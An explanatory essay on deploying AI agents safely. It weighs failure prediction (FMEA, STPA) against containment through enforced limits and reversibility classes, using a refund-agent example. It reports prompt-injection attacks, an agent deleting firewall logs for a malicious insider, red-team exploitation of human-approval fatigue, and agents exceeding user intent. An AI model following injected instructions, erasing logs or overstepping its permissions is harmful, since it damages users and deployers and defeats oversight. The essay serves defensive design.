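# Deploying AI agents: predicting failures, limiting what agents can do, and recovering from mistakes

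## The two approaches to deploying an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools that read or change things outside it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says that definitions vary but most include some independent planning, decision-making and action. The model is usually a large language model, as in a chatbot. A person reads a chatbot's answer and decides what to do about it, but an agent acts without waiting for that decision. *The Agentic Governance Gap* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes an agent's output as "an action already taken", such as a payment or a changed record.

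An agent acts through tool calls, each of which is a request to a program or service. The model only produces text. When that text names a tool and gives the details, such as an $80 refund on order 4417, ordinary software around the model passes the request to the payment service, which moves the money. The service's reply goes back to the model as new input, and the model produces the next request. This loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. An agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen the situation with further actions based on it, as the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warned in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

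An online retailer, for example, might use a refund agent that can read orders, edit customer records, issue refunds, send emails and delete records. A session covers one customer's case from the opening message to the close. In each session, the agent makes up to 12 consequential tool calls, which are calls that change something outside the agent. If a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, refunds the price, notes the refund in the customer's record and emails a confirmation. The first call only reads data, and the other three are consequential. A case with several orders, a new address and a duplicate account to delete might need all 12.

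These powers can be more dangerous together than separately. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes analyzing security by looking for a source, through which an outsider can influence the agent, together with a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here, a customer's message is a source and the email tool is a sink. A retailer that reviewed each power separately could easily miss that an agent able to read orders and send emails can also send one customer's order history to another.

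A deployment is the model and everything the organisation puts around it. Permissions determine which tools and records the agent can use. At approval points, the agent must wait for a person's consent. Backups keep earlier copies of the data, and logs record what the agent did. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, how much it chooses its own steps. Autonomy ranges from a person approving every action to people at most auditing the actions afterwards. Without changing the model, the retailer can reduce the agent's action-space by withholding the delete tool, or keep the tool and reduce the agent's autonomy by having an employee approve each deletion.

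Two retailers could therefore run the same model, have agents that misread messages equally often, and still face very different risks. One gives its agent an administrator's password to the whole customer database and keeps no backups. The other copies its records every hour, and its payment service rejects any refund above $100.

That $100 ceiling is an enforced limit, meaning that software or permissions outside the model impose it. If the ceiling were only a line in the agent's instructions, the model might not follow it. IMDA advises organisations to enforce human approval through system-level controls where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes a scenario in which a company gives a software-update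 agent broad write access to its file system. A malicious insider from outside the IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Better instructions might have prevented the deletion, but only withholding write access to the logs would have been certain to.

*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at large companies. More than half said their teams use AI that can act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents let automated checks alone clear some changes to live systems, or plan to within a year, down from 75% a month earlier.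 Much of the work agents do is still simple. In a survey of 500 enterprises cited by *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Business Standard, 2026), almost 60% said their most advanced agents do rules-based tasks.

### Identifying failures and guarding against each

A failure mode is a type of failure, such as refunding the same order twice. If one customer received an extra $80 on Tuesday because of a double refund, that is an instance of the failure mode. Under the failure-prediction approach, a deployer lists the failure modes, adds a safeguard against each, and then deploys the agent. The most extreme version is exhaustive failure prediction, in which the deployer tries to identify every failure mode, and a safeguard for each, before the agent goes live.

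The method comes from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a standard exercise in older branches of engineering. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts it as AI-FMEA. For each failure mode, the analyst writes down the causes, the signals that would reveal it, and the controls that would prevent it or limit its effects. The analysis covers human processes, adversaries and governance as well as data, models, tools and operating environments.

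The timeout, one of the tool failures on its list, shows how the exercise could help with the refund agent. The payment service carries out a refund but replies too late, so the agent receives an error message and issues the refund again. The cause is the timeout, the signal is two refunds against one order number, and the control is a payment service that recognises the repeated request and refuses it. An analyst who had written out that row before launch would have prevented the second refund with little effort. Without it, the retailer might not learn of the problem until it checked its accounts at the end of the month.

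Microsoft has argued for this way of working more persistently than most. Its *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) gave engineers a catalogue of ways such systems can fail. A year later, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) explained how to use it. A team goes through the categories one by one, works out whether and when each failure could arise in its own system, and checks that some control would catch or stop it. The Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends the same approach for groups of agents that work together. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds severity ratings based on the scope of the harm, its reversibility, the agent's autonomy and the chance of detecting the problem first, though these are the researchers' own judgements and nobody has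 validated them against real losses.

The best argument for predicting failures is that safeguards fail too, and in ways that people can learn about beforehand. Microsoft's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, spent twelve months testing agents in use and exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. People who see too many requests stop reading them, and a series of small steps can add up to something that no reviewer would have approved as a whole. A retailer that required approval for large refunds without asking how approval fails would have trusted a control with a known defect. Predicting failures early also helps because some protections, such as verified identities for agents that pass work to one another, cost far less to build in at the start than to add later, according to Microsoft.

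None of this requires the list to be complete, and its proponents do not say that it is. The 2026 update added seven categories, and the red team had disproved some of the earlier predictions and found failures that nobody had anticipated. The Gradient Institute conceded in 2025 that there was little data on real-world failures of agent systems. Researchers who study risk have long disagreed about how much can be predicted under those conditions, and about whether to anticipate dangers or build the resilience to absorb them.

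### Limiting the damage and preparing to recover

Advocates of the containment approach assume that some failures will be unexpected. They focus on limiting an agent's reach and on preparing to repair any damage that still occurs. An agent's reach, which engineers often call its blast radius, is everything one mistaken action can affect before the agent needs a new authorisation.

This approach relies on bounded controls, which limit what the agent can do or reach whatever the cause of its error. The $100 ceiling holds whether the model misreads a price, a customer deceives it or a faulty update scrambles the order data, and nobody at the retailer had to anticipate those causes. If all 12 consequential calls in a session are refunds, the retailer can lose at most $1,200 in that session. But a fault that affects 1,000 sessions could cost $1.2 million, so the retailer also needs a cap on total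 daily refunds.

OpenAI reached this position through its work on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. One such attack on ChatGPT, an email disguised as routine personnel work, succeeded 50% of the time in testing with a particular user request. Filters that sort malicious text from harmless text usually miss such attacks, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI's answer borrows from how companies manage human customer-service staff. A company gives its staff rules but expects some customers to mislead them anyway, so its systems cap the refunds a customer can receive. OpenAI likewise aims to constrain the impact of manipulation "even if it succeeds". It still works on prevention, and says that most of the attacks it knows of fail because training causes the model to refuse,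 so the limits are meant for the attacks that get through.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, describes language models as "inherently confusable" and advises designers to reduce the risk and impact of prompt injection instead of hoping for a complete fix. The NCSC also says, as vendors seldom do, that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use of the technology.

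Others extend the argument from attacks to ordinary errors. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) assumes that agents will fail and focuses on how well the surrounding architecture keeps those failures from damaging the business. It cites a benchmark of 693 agent runs on which even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 41.1% accuracy at locating the step that went wrong. For errors in tool use, accuracy was 11.6%. These figures only loosely support the assumption, because the benchmark measures diagnosis, not how often agents err, and those models are now well behind the best. But the assumption holds even if errors are rare. An agent that errs once in 10,000 sessions will err about once a day at a retailer with 10,000 sessions a day.

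Limits on an agent don't prevent all damage, so the containment approach also needs ways to recover. Restoration returns the affected state exactly to what it was, as when the retailer copies a deleted customer record back from a backup. Compensation is a further action that makes up for an effect that can't be exactly reversed. If a customer waited three weeks for a refund because the agent sent it to the wrong account, the retailer can pay the refund and add a voucher, but it can't undo the wait. Neither remedy works for an irreversible action, such as disclosing a secret, so the containment approach has to rely on prevention. In the model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), only removing the agent's ability to take such an action lowers the risk.

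Containment also requires foresight, because the retailer must know which actions the agent can take and the worst result of each. The agent's permissions show the five actions it can take, whereas there is no complete list of what might cause a bad refund. The worst result of an action is harder to determine, since an email can be trivial or ruinous depending on its contents and recipient.

### Why most guidance contains both

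Most organisations that publish advice recommend both approaches. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance, issued by six agencies, opens by telling organisations to "anticipate what could go wrong". It recommends threat modelling (a systematic search for the ways an attacker might get in) and System Theoretic Process Analysis (a search for hazards in the interactions between components). It closes by telling organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. IMDA likewise asks companies to assess risks before deployment, but it acknowledges that companies cannot anticipate every risk and recommends limits on access, a gradual rollout and continuous monitoring. Chatterjee wants a live inventory of every agent's failure modes, as well as the ability to show at any time that any action was "bounded,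 authorized, and reversible". Microsoft catalogues failures at length, but it also recommends stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse or could cause widespread damage.

This advice is sensible, but it gives a deployer a long list of good practices and no way to divide a limited budget among them. The agencies rank containment above efficiency but do not rank it against prediction.

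### Will it fail, how far will it spread, and can anyone repair it?

Part of the difficulty is that discussions of agent risk don't distinguish between how likely an error is, how far its effects spread and how likely it is to be fixed. IMDA treats autonomy and task complexity as factors in likelihood, and groups the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions under impact. This works for an overall risk score but is less useful for deciding what to build, because a retailer uses permissions and caps to limit how far an error spreads, but backups, logs and people who check them to make it easier to fix.

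The frequency, reach and reversibility of the refund agent's errors can vary independently. The agent might often enter phone numbers in the wrong format, but each error affects one field and takes a minute to correct. It might once send a badly formed delete request that removes 40,000 customer records, but the retailer can restore almost all of them if it has a recent backup that the agent could not alter. Or it might email a customer's new address to a former partner she has moved away from. This may happen only once in the agent's lifetime and involve a single message, but the retailer cannot undo it. A more accurate model would make all three errors less common but no easier to repair.

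Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?* that permission to call a tool does not establish whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it. In their controlled experiments with files, databases and browsers, recovery depended on whether the system had captured the earlier state, what had changed since, and the route the repair took. For example, a deletion that could be repaired one day may be permanent the next if the overnight backup fails. Recoverability, the chance that someone notices a harmful action in time and then corrects it, is therefore a property of the whole deployment.

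IMDA describes a case that shows how easily an assessment of reversibility can overlook the time before a mistake is noticed. Dayos, a company that sells business automation, scored every type of request to its own IT help desk on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse the action and whether a person could realistically review each step. It did not score how likely the agent was to get the request wrong. About 60% of tickets, including password resets and access requests, scored as low in severity and fully reversible. The agent now handles these without an engineer, subject to an audit of a sample every two weeks. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can easily change it back but cannot retrieve whatever the impostor copied in the meantime, and the next audit may be up to two weeks away.

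## How much failure prediction is possible, and what to predict

A real failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists many failures like the timeout that causes a double refund, each with its signal and its control. The analysts then score the failures to decide which to deal with first.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes how hospitals carry out the procedure. A team from several professions chooses a risky process, maps it as a flowchart and lists possible failures, with their causes and effects. For each failure, the team scores severity, probability and detectability, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number. It then recommends changes to reduce the risk.

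The retailer's team might include an engineer, an accountant and someone from customer service. They could score the double refund on the scales in *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study that applies FMEA to exams. An $80 loss is "minor", so severity is 4. The payment service is often slow on busy days, so occurrence is "medium", or 6. A high detection score means a failure is hard to notice. Nobody is likely to spot the second refund before the monthly accounts, so detection is 7. The risk priority number is 4 × 6 × 7 = 168. If the payment service starts refusing repeated requests, occurrence might fall to 1 and the risk priority number to 28.

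The same team might then score the email that reveals a customer's new address to her former partner. Severity is 10, occurrence is 2 because the error is rare, and detection is 8. The product is 160, which is lower than the score for the $80 overpayment, so the team would fix the overpayment before an error that could put someone in physical danger.

The problem comes from multiplying the scores, which are ranks. They put failures in order but don't measure the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but isn't necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying it by another rank has no clear meaning. Shebl and colleagues, drawing on an earlier critique by Bowles, show how strangely the product behaves. With occurrence and detection both at 8, raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 points. With occurrence at 3 and detection at 8, raising severity from 8 to 9 adds only 24.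 The product can take only 120 of the values from 1 to 1,000, and 24 different combinations of scores produce the value 120.

A team can use the list of failures from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) without multiplying the scores. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) adapted FMEA to sort the problems that monitoring software finds in a running agent system. They replaced detectability with exposure, meaning how widely and how long a failure has effects, and tied each of four severity levels to a fixed response, from halting the process to handling the problem automatically. In 220 runs of a simulated audit system, these rules sent 243 findings to people and 10,210 to automatic tracking.

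The same experiment shows the risk of predicting the wrong failures. Boston and colleagues planted errors in the audit documents, but the monitors' results on those documents looked the same as their results on clean ones, because faults in how the system's stages fitted together masked the planted errors. This was one early-stage system, and the researchers already knew about its faults, but a new agent could easily have similar faults that its deployer doesn't know about.

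### Why a complete list is out of reach

Suppose an agent has 20 tools and makes 12 tool calls in a session. It can choose any of the 20 at each step, so there are 20^12 possible sequences, or about 4.1 × 10^15. A computer that checked a million sequences every second would need about 130 years to check them all. The refund agent has only five powers, but 12 calls still allow 5^12 sequences, or about 244 million.

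These figures count only the order of the tools. A refund call also needs an amount and an order number, an email can contain almost any text, and each sequence could follow from countless customer messages. A sequence that was safe in testing might also fail a month later. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* includes among the causes of failure changes to a tool's interface and nondeterminism, where the same request produces different results at different times.

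The calculation rules out checking every sequence, but FMEA doesn't require that. Most sequences are harmless, and millions of the harmful ones go wrong in the same way. For example, a double refund is the same failure whether the agent read the order once or three times beforehand. Whether a competent team can list the failure modes matters more than whether it can check every sequence.

Shebl and colleagues tested failure prediction in two English teaching hospitals. Two teams analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, and listed possible failures. The researchers compared these lists with three years of incident reports. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of types that the teams had identified. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported type of incident. The teams' estimates of how often each failure occurred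 bore little relation to how often staff reported it.

The comparison of frequencies is weak evidence because the sample is small and staff don't report every mistake. The missed doses are more informative because the teams knew the work of giving antibiotics well. A flowchart may encourage people to ask how each step could go wrong and to forget that the step might not happen. A team at the retailer could make the same mistake by listing every kind of bad refund but overlooking refunds the agent fails to pay.

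### Working back from unacceptable losses

FMEA also tends to miss accidents in which no part fails. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes one such accident, the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected a landing. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but the software requirements didn't mention it. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

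Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) deals with such cases by starting from the losses and working back. A loss is an outcome that the people involved would find unacceptable, such as a customer being harmed because the retailer revealed her address. According to guidance published on Eclipse, a website for open-source software projects, descriptions of losses should not mention particular components or causes, so the retailer's list should not refer to the email tool or prompt injection.

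The analyst next identifies hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. For the refund agent, one hazard is that an email containing one customer's address is about to go to someone else. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI, inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint. For the refund agent, the constraint is that an email may contain a customer's address only if it is going to that customer.

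The second step is to map who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets. The agent sends commands to the email service and the customer database and gets their replies as feedback. An employee may be able to stop the agent.

The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that create a hazard in a particular context. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the lander's unsafe control action as a command to disable the thrusters while the spacecraft is in the air. For the refund agent, the unsafe control action would be sending order details while someone other than the account holder controls the mailbox.

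The final step is to work out how this could happen. Perhaps the couple once shared an email account and the customer never removed it from her profile. Her former partner writes from that account to ask where a parcel is going, and the agent replies with the delivery address. The database returns the right record, the email service delivers the message, and the agent answers the question. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a loss can occur even when every component works properly. A team that asked only how the email service might fail would think of bounced and duplicate messages but could miss this case.

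In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. They listed the people the agent affects and what each of them values, then treated the violation of each value as a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. In their example, the agent moves a work meeting that clashes with an appointment at a sexual health clinic, and tells colleagues why. Other attendees value timely notice, so a late message is also a loss. Starting from people's needs therefore helps to identify omissions, the type of failure that the hospital teams overlooked.

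Doshi and colleagues then wrote the requirements as rules that software could check, and tested them with Alloy, a program for analysing formal models. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found a sequence of actions that leaked private data. With them, it searched every sequence up to a set length and found no violation. Such rules partly solve the problem of enumeration, because a rule that applies to every outgoing email covers sequences nobody has thought of. But the test used a small model of the agent and its tools, not a working product, and the rules work only if someone has correctly labelled the private data.

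Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with older methods, STPA has found all the accident scenarios those methods found and many more, at a lower cost. This claim deserves some caution because they are describing their own method and cite workshops devoted to it. STPA's last step also depends on imagination, and no analyst can know that they have thought of every scenario. The losses are much easier to list, at least for an agent with a narrow job. Doshi and colleagues limit their approach to such agents because a general-purpose agent does too many things for anyone to state its safety requirements precisely.

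### Wildavsky's case for resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that people spend too much on foreseeing dangers. In April 1979, days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he argued in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979) against demanding proof of safety before trying anything new. He reasoned that the harms that might occur are endless compared with those that have occurred, and that ruling them out one by one is very expensive. Money spent this way can't be used to deal with an accident that nobody predicted. He favoured more resilience, meaning the ability to overcome unexpected difficulties after they occur.

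His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) develops this into a general theory in which resilience is usually the better strategy. In an article on Econlib, an economics website, Wildavsky and Adam Wildavsky explain that anticipation requires knowing what harm to expect, how probable it is and what would prevent it without making things worse. The retailer knows all of this about the timeout, so it should fix it. It has no such knowledge of a failure that will first appear after next month's model update, but backups, spare staff and good records would help whatever the cause.

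Precautions can also create new problems. In *Nuclear Power Regulation*, Wildavsky and Nichols warned that safety systems in nuclear plants may interfere with one another. At the retailer, a rule that locks an account after a suspicious refund might lock out the employee trying to reverse the refund.

Wildavsky wanted a balance between anticipation and resilience, and wrote in 1979 that relying on resilience for everything would overload people's ability to respond. He favored guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils, and his book *Searching for Safety* accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In a review of the book, Katzman (1988) thought anticipation was fruitful for familiar technologies whose consequences aren't catastrophic, but difficult or impossible for unfamiliar ones. The two positions are compatible if Wildavsky's is about when prediction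 is worth attempting and Katzman's is about when it is likely to succeed. Together they show that the worst dangers of new technologies, which most need prediction, may also be the hardest to predict.

The main reply to Wildavsky is that learning from a failure requires surviving it. He was mostly concerned with whole societies, where competitors can learn from the mistake that bankrupted a company. The bankrupt company doesn't benefit from that lesson, and a customer whose address leaked gains nothing when the retailer improves its procedures. Katzman noted that the least acceptable technologies are those that benefit many people but concentrate the losses on a few victims, and he criticised Wildavsky for dismissing lawsuits for damages, which help to spread those losses.

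Trial and error also works best when errors happen slowly. If a faulty update causes errors in 1,000 refund sessions before anyone notices, the retailer learns only one lesson from all of them. Resilience is therefore a reasonable strategy for the refund agent's ordinary mistakes only if each is small, visible and repairable.

*Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, a paper on probabilistic risk assessment, suggests that carrying out an assessment several times could also make people better at responding to events that nobody had listed. The paper offers this as an idea and doesn't measure the effect. If the idea is right, the retailer would benefit from its FMEA even if the next failure wasn't on the list.

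### Twelve failure modes in 695 incidents

Whether anyone can list the kinds of agent failure is partly an empirical question. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied it using two public collections of AI incidents, which held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched by product name, the collections' "agentic" tag and words in the titles, and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They excluded 255 because the system was not a deployed agent, no harm occurred, or the failure did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it, which left 695 incidents.

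Two researchers described what had gone wrong in a random 200 of these and grouped the descriptions into failure modes, revising the groups more than sixteen times. The same two researchers independently coded 139 incidents to check whether the definitions could be applied consistently. Using outsiders would have been a better test of whether other people could apply them. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure modes, which is high for judgements of this kind.

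The researchers also recorded how autonomous the agent was in each case. Autonomy was low if a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and high if the agent took the lead while people delegated, approved or watched.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | High-autonomy incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | The agent does more, or reaches further, than the user meant to allow | 261 | 91 |
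| Unclear provenance | Users can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 40 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 38 |
| Unclear agent role | Users don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
| Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 36 |
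| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but there is no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent's behaviour moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 13 |
| Unhealthy dependency | Users come to rely on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they once handled themselves | 54 | 5 |
| Overextension of authority | Permissions given for one purpose extend to others | 44 | 28 |
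| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person doesn't work | 42 | 17 |
| No effective repair | Those affected can't undo or correct the result, or get a remedy | 42 | 20 |
| Limited visibility | Users can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 |

The counts add up to more than 695 because one incident can involve several modes. All twelve modes occurred at both levels of autonomy.

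To check what their search had missed, Wang and colleagues randomly sampled 280 of the 2,775 records it had not returned and found 23 relevant incidents. At that rate, the search missed about 228 incidents, roughly a quarter of all the relevant ones. But all 23 fit failure modes they had already identified. It may therefore be possible to list the kinds of failure even though nobody can find every incident.

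This evidence is encouraging but limited. Even if 12% of the missed incidents needed a new failure mode, a sample of 23 would contain none about one time in twenty. The categories are also very broad. "Boundary violation" covers both an image tool that lightened a student's skin and an agent that bought eggs when asked only to find them. A broad enough category can fit almost any new incident without helping anyone predict it. Microsoft's more technical catalogue, by contrast, needed new categories within about a year.

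The incidents also come from public reports, which probably overrepresent severe harms, consumer products and events covered in English. Companies seldom publish the failures they catch internally. The counts therefore don't measure how often deployed agents fail, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences between them. Of the 695 incidents, 453 involved low autonomy, so a collection mostly involving more autonomous agents might have produced different categories. The study does not cover failures that occur entirely between agents.

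Even so, the list is useful to a deployer because most of its entries describe a person's position rather than a technical cause. "No effective repair" prompts the retailer to ask whether it could recover a file that an agent deleted, though it doesn't explain why the agent deleted it. Wang and colleagues recommend going through the modes before deployment and asking what people will be able to see, limit, stop and undo.

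### Every limit depends on a prediction

Even enforced limits depend on predicting how an agent could fail, because someone must decide what to limit. The retailer's $100 ceiling on refunds reflects a prediction that refunds are how the agent could lose money. If the agent can also add store credit by editing a customer's record, it could give away $5,000 without issuing a refund.

Thrust reversers help a plane slow down after landing but are dangerous in the air, so software keeps them locked until the plane is on the ground. The software detects this partly from the weight on the wheels. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev that landed so softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012 that the weight switches didn't activate, and the reversers stayed locked. The pilots, expecting the reversers to deploy, increased engine power to stop sooner, but the plane accelerated and hit a highway embankment.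 The software worked as designed, but its designers had not foreseen that a plane could be on the runway without triggering the switches.

A limit can also cause trouble in a setting its designers never considered. Leveson and Thomas report that a car rental company in Washington State fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When the cars travelled on ferries, the device disabled them during the crossing, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

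Containment does need foresight, as the objection says, and a deployer who treats limits as a substitute for thinking will choose bad ones. But that doesn't mean it needs as much foresight as predicting every failure. To set a spending limit, the retailer must list every way the agent can give away value, which it can do by inspecting a handful of tools and their permissions. It can then check this list by trying to exceed the limit. The list also stays the same when the retailer replaces the model, whereas the likely causes of a bad refund may change.

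This advantage depends on knowing what the permissions allow. In one incident that Wang and colleagues cite, an access token issued for managing web domains could also delete a company's live database. The advantage also depends on being able to recognise the harmful effect. A payment service can easily check that $140 is more than $100, but software that inspects outgoing emails may not detect that the title of a calendar entry reveals a medical condition. Limits therefore need the most prediction when the harm depends on what a message means to its recipient.

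### Which predictions a deployer still needs

For each of the agent's powers, the retailer needs to predict the loss it could cause, how far that loss could reach, and the chances of recovery. If the agent deletes customer records, for example, customers can't get refunds or deliveries because the retailer no longer knows who they are. The reach is the largest number of records one request can remove. Recovery depends on the state of the backups, how soon someone would notice, and how long restoring the records would take. The retailer can predict all of this without knowing why the agent would make the request.

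Predicting how a failure could happen is still worthwhile in some cases. Known errors with easy fixes, such as the timeout, belong on the list because preventing them takes less work than repairing them. The safeguards need the same study. An FMEA of the backup system might be more valuable than another one of the refund process, because the retailer relies on backups to recover from errors it hasn't predicted.

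Knowing how a failure could happen matters most when recovery is impossible, as when a retailer's agent emails an address to a former partner. To prevent this, the retailer must either work out in detail what could lead the agent to send such an email or stop it from sending addresses at all.

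## Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

Permissions show what an agent can reach, but not whether anyone could repair the damage it causes. Waghmare and Sufi propose sorting tool calls into five Reversibility Classes, R0 to R4, and suggest how much autonomy an agent should have in each.

| Class | Name | What recovery involves | Suggested autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
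| R1 | Restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state, before any outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify someone |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask first, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Help from a person or outside process, or unlimited effort; includes changes to access, credentials, availability and physical things | Ask every time |
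| R4 | Irreversible | No remedy exists, as with disclosure or permanent destruction | Never act alone |

A class describes a call that succeeds as requested, so it doesn't cover a payment service that crashes halfway through a refund. If a call has several effects, the hardest one to undo determines its class. An unclassified call counts as R4. The agent can't take an R4 action on its own initiative, but a person can authorise it.

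R1 is the class of changes an agent can make without asking, and a change must meet three requirements to belong to it. A version history, or a copy made before the call, must contain the full earlier state. The agent must already have permission to restore that state without a person's help. Finally, the change must not have been seen, received or acted on by anyone outside.

Suppose the agent enters the wrong delivery address for a customer. An audit log that shows the old address provides the information needed to restore it, but that may not be enough to undo the mistake. The agent may not have permission to change the address back, and correcting the record won't recall a parcel that a courier has already delivered.

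### Classifying the refund agent's tools

The refund agent has five tools, but assigning each tool a single class would be misleading, because the class often depends on the details of the call and on what the retailer has set up around it.

| Call | Setting | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Read an order | The lookup changes nothing | R0 |
| Correct a misspelt name | The system saves the old spelling, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | R1 |
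| Change the email address a customer logs in with | The change affects who can get into the account | R3 |
| Refund a bank transfer | The customer hasn't yet supplied account details | R2 |
| Refund a card payment | Recovering the money depends on the customer | R3, or R2 within a budget |
| Delete a customer record | The agent can restore a saved copy, and no outsider is affected | R1 |
| Delete a customer record | Only a database administrator can restore the copy | R3 |
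| Delete a customer record | No copy exists | R4 |
| Email a customer | Someone outside the company receives the text | R4 |

Refunds are the hardest actions to classify. According to *Refund and cancel payments*, from the large payment company Stripe, a refund can go only to the payment method the customer used, and refunds can't total more than the original charge, so the retailer knows the most it can lose on an order. Staff can cancel some card refunds for a short time, but only from Stripe's Dashboard, so an agent that uses Stripe's programming interface can't. After that, Stripe's *Canceling a refund* tells the business to create a new charge for the customer, who keeps the money if they ignore the payment link.

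On a strict reading, a card refund is R3 because recovery depends on someone outside the company. A retailer willing to write off mistakes of up to $100 could reasonably treat small refunds as R2 and give the agent a budget for them. Some bank transfers are easier to reverse because Stripe first emails the customer for account details, and the agent can cancel the refund through the API until the customer supplies them. This still isn't R1, because the customer may have read the email and expect to be paid.

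An email to a customer is R4 even when it is harmless, because nobody can make the recipient forget it. Stripe can also notify customers automatically when they get a refund, but Waghmare and Sufi don't treat these incidental notices as disclosure. They classify a refund by whether anyone can recover from the refund itself. Counting every notification as disclosure would put many more actions in R4.

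Software can account for these details with rules that examine a call's arguments (the values the agent supplies, such as an amount or a recipient). In Waghmare and Sufi's system, a tool starts in the class of its broadest effect, and a call moves to a lower class only if it matches a narrowly defined safe form. The absence of an obviously dangerous word isn't enough. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data.

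The retailer can also lower an action's class by changing the system the agent works in. For example, private edits can move to R1 if the system copies each customer record before the agent edits it. The system must confirm the copy before each call, and if the copy fails, the call returns to its original class. No such change can lower the class of a disclosure.

Other definitions classify the same tools differently. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction, and a settled payment as irreversible. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong delivery date, but not if it gave a woman's address to her former partner. A retailer that uses someone else's classification should therefore check what counts as a remedy under it.

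Calling an action compensable assumes that someone can find out whether it happened. Otherwise, the remedy can itself be a mistake. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes a program that gets no reply to a payment request and issues a refund to be safe. If the payment never went through, the refund gives away money. After a timeout, the refund agent could similarly send a voucher to make up for a refund that had in fact succeeded.

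### Labels for 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 servers, using AI to help draft the classifications. The servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 tools (62.1%) in R0, 31 (5.8%) in R1, 18 (3.4%) in R2, 39 (7.3%) in R3 and 115 (21.5%) in R4. Of the 203 tools that can change something, more than half are in R4, and only the 31 in R1 are restorable.

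These shares count tools, not how often agents use them. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's own model, Claude, judged only 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls to be irreversible. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may edit the same files many times, so the average is a poor guide to customer-service agents. When the refund agent handles the broken lamp, one of its four calls sends an email, so 25% of its calls are R4.

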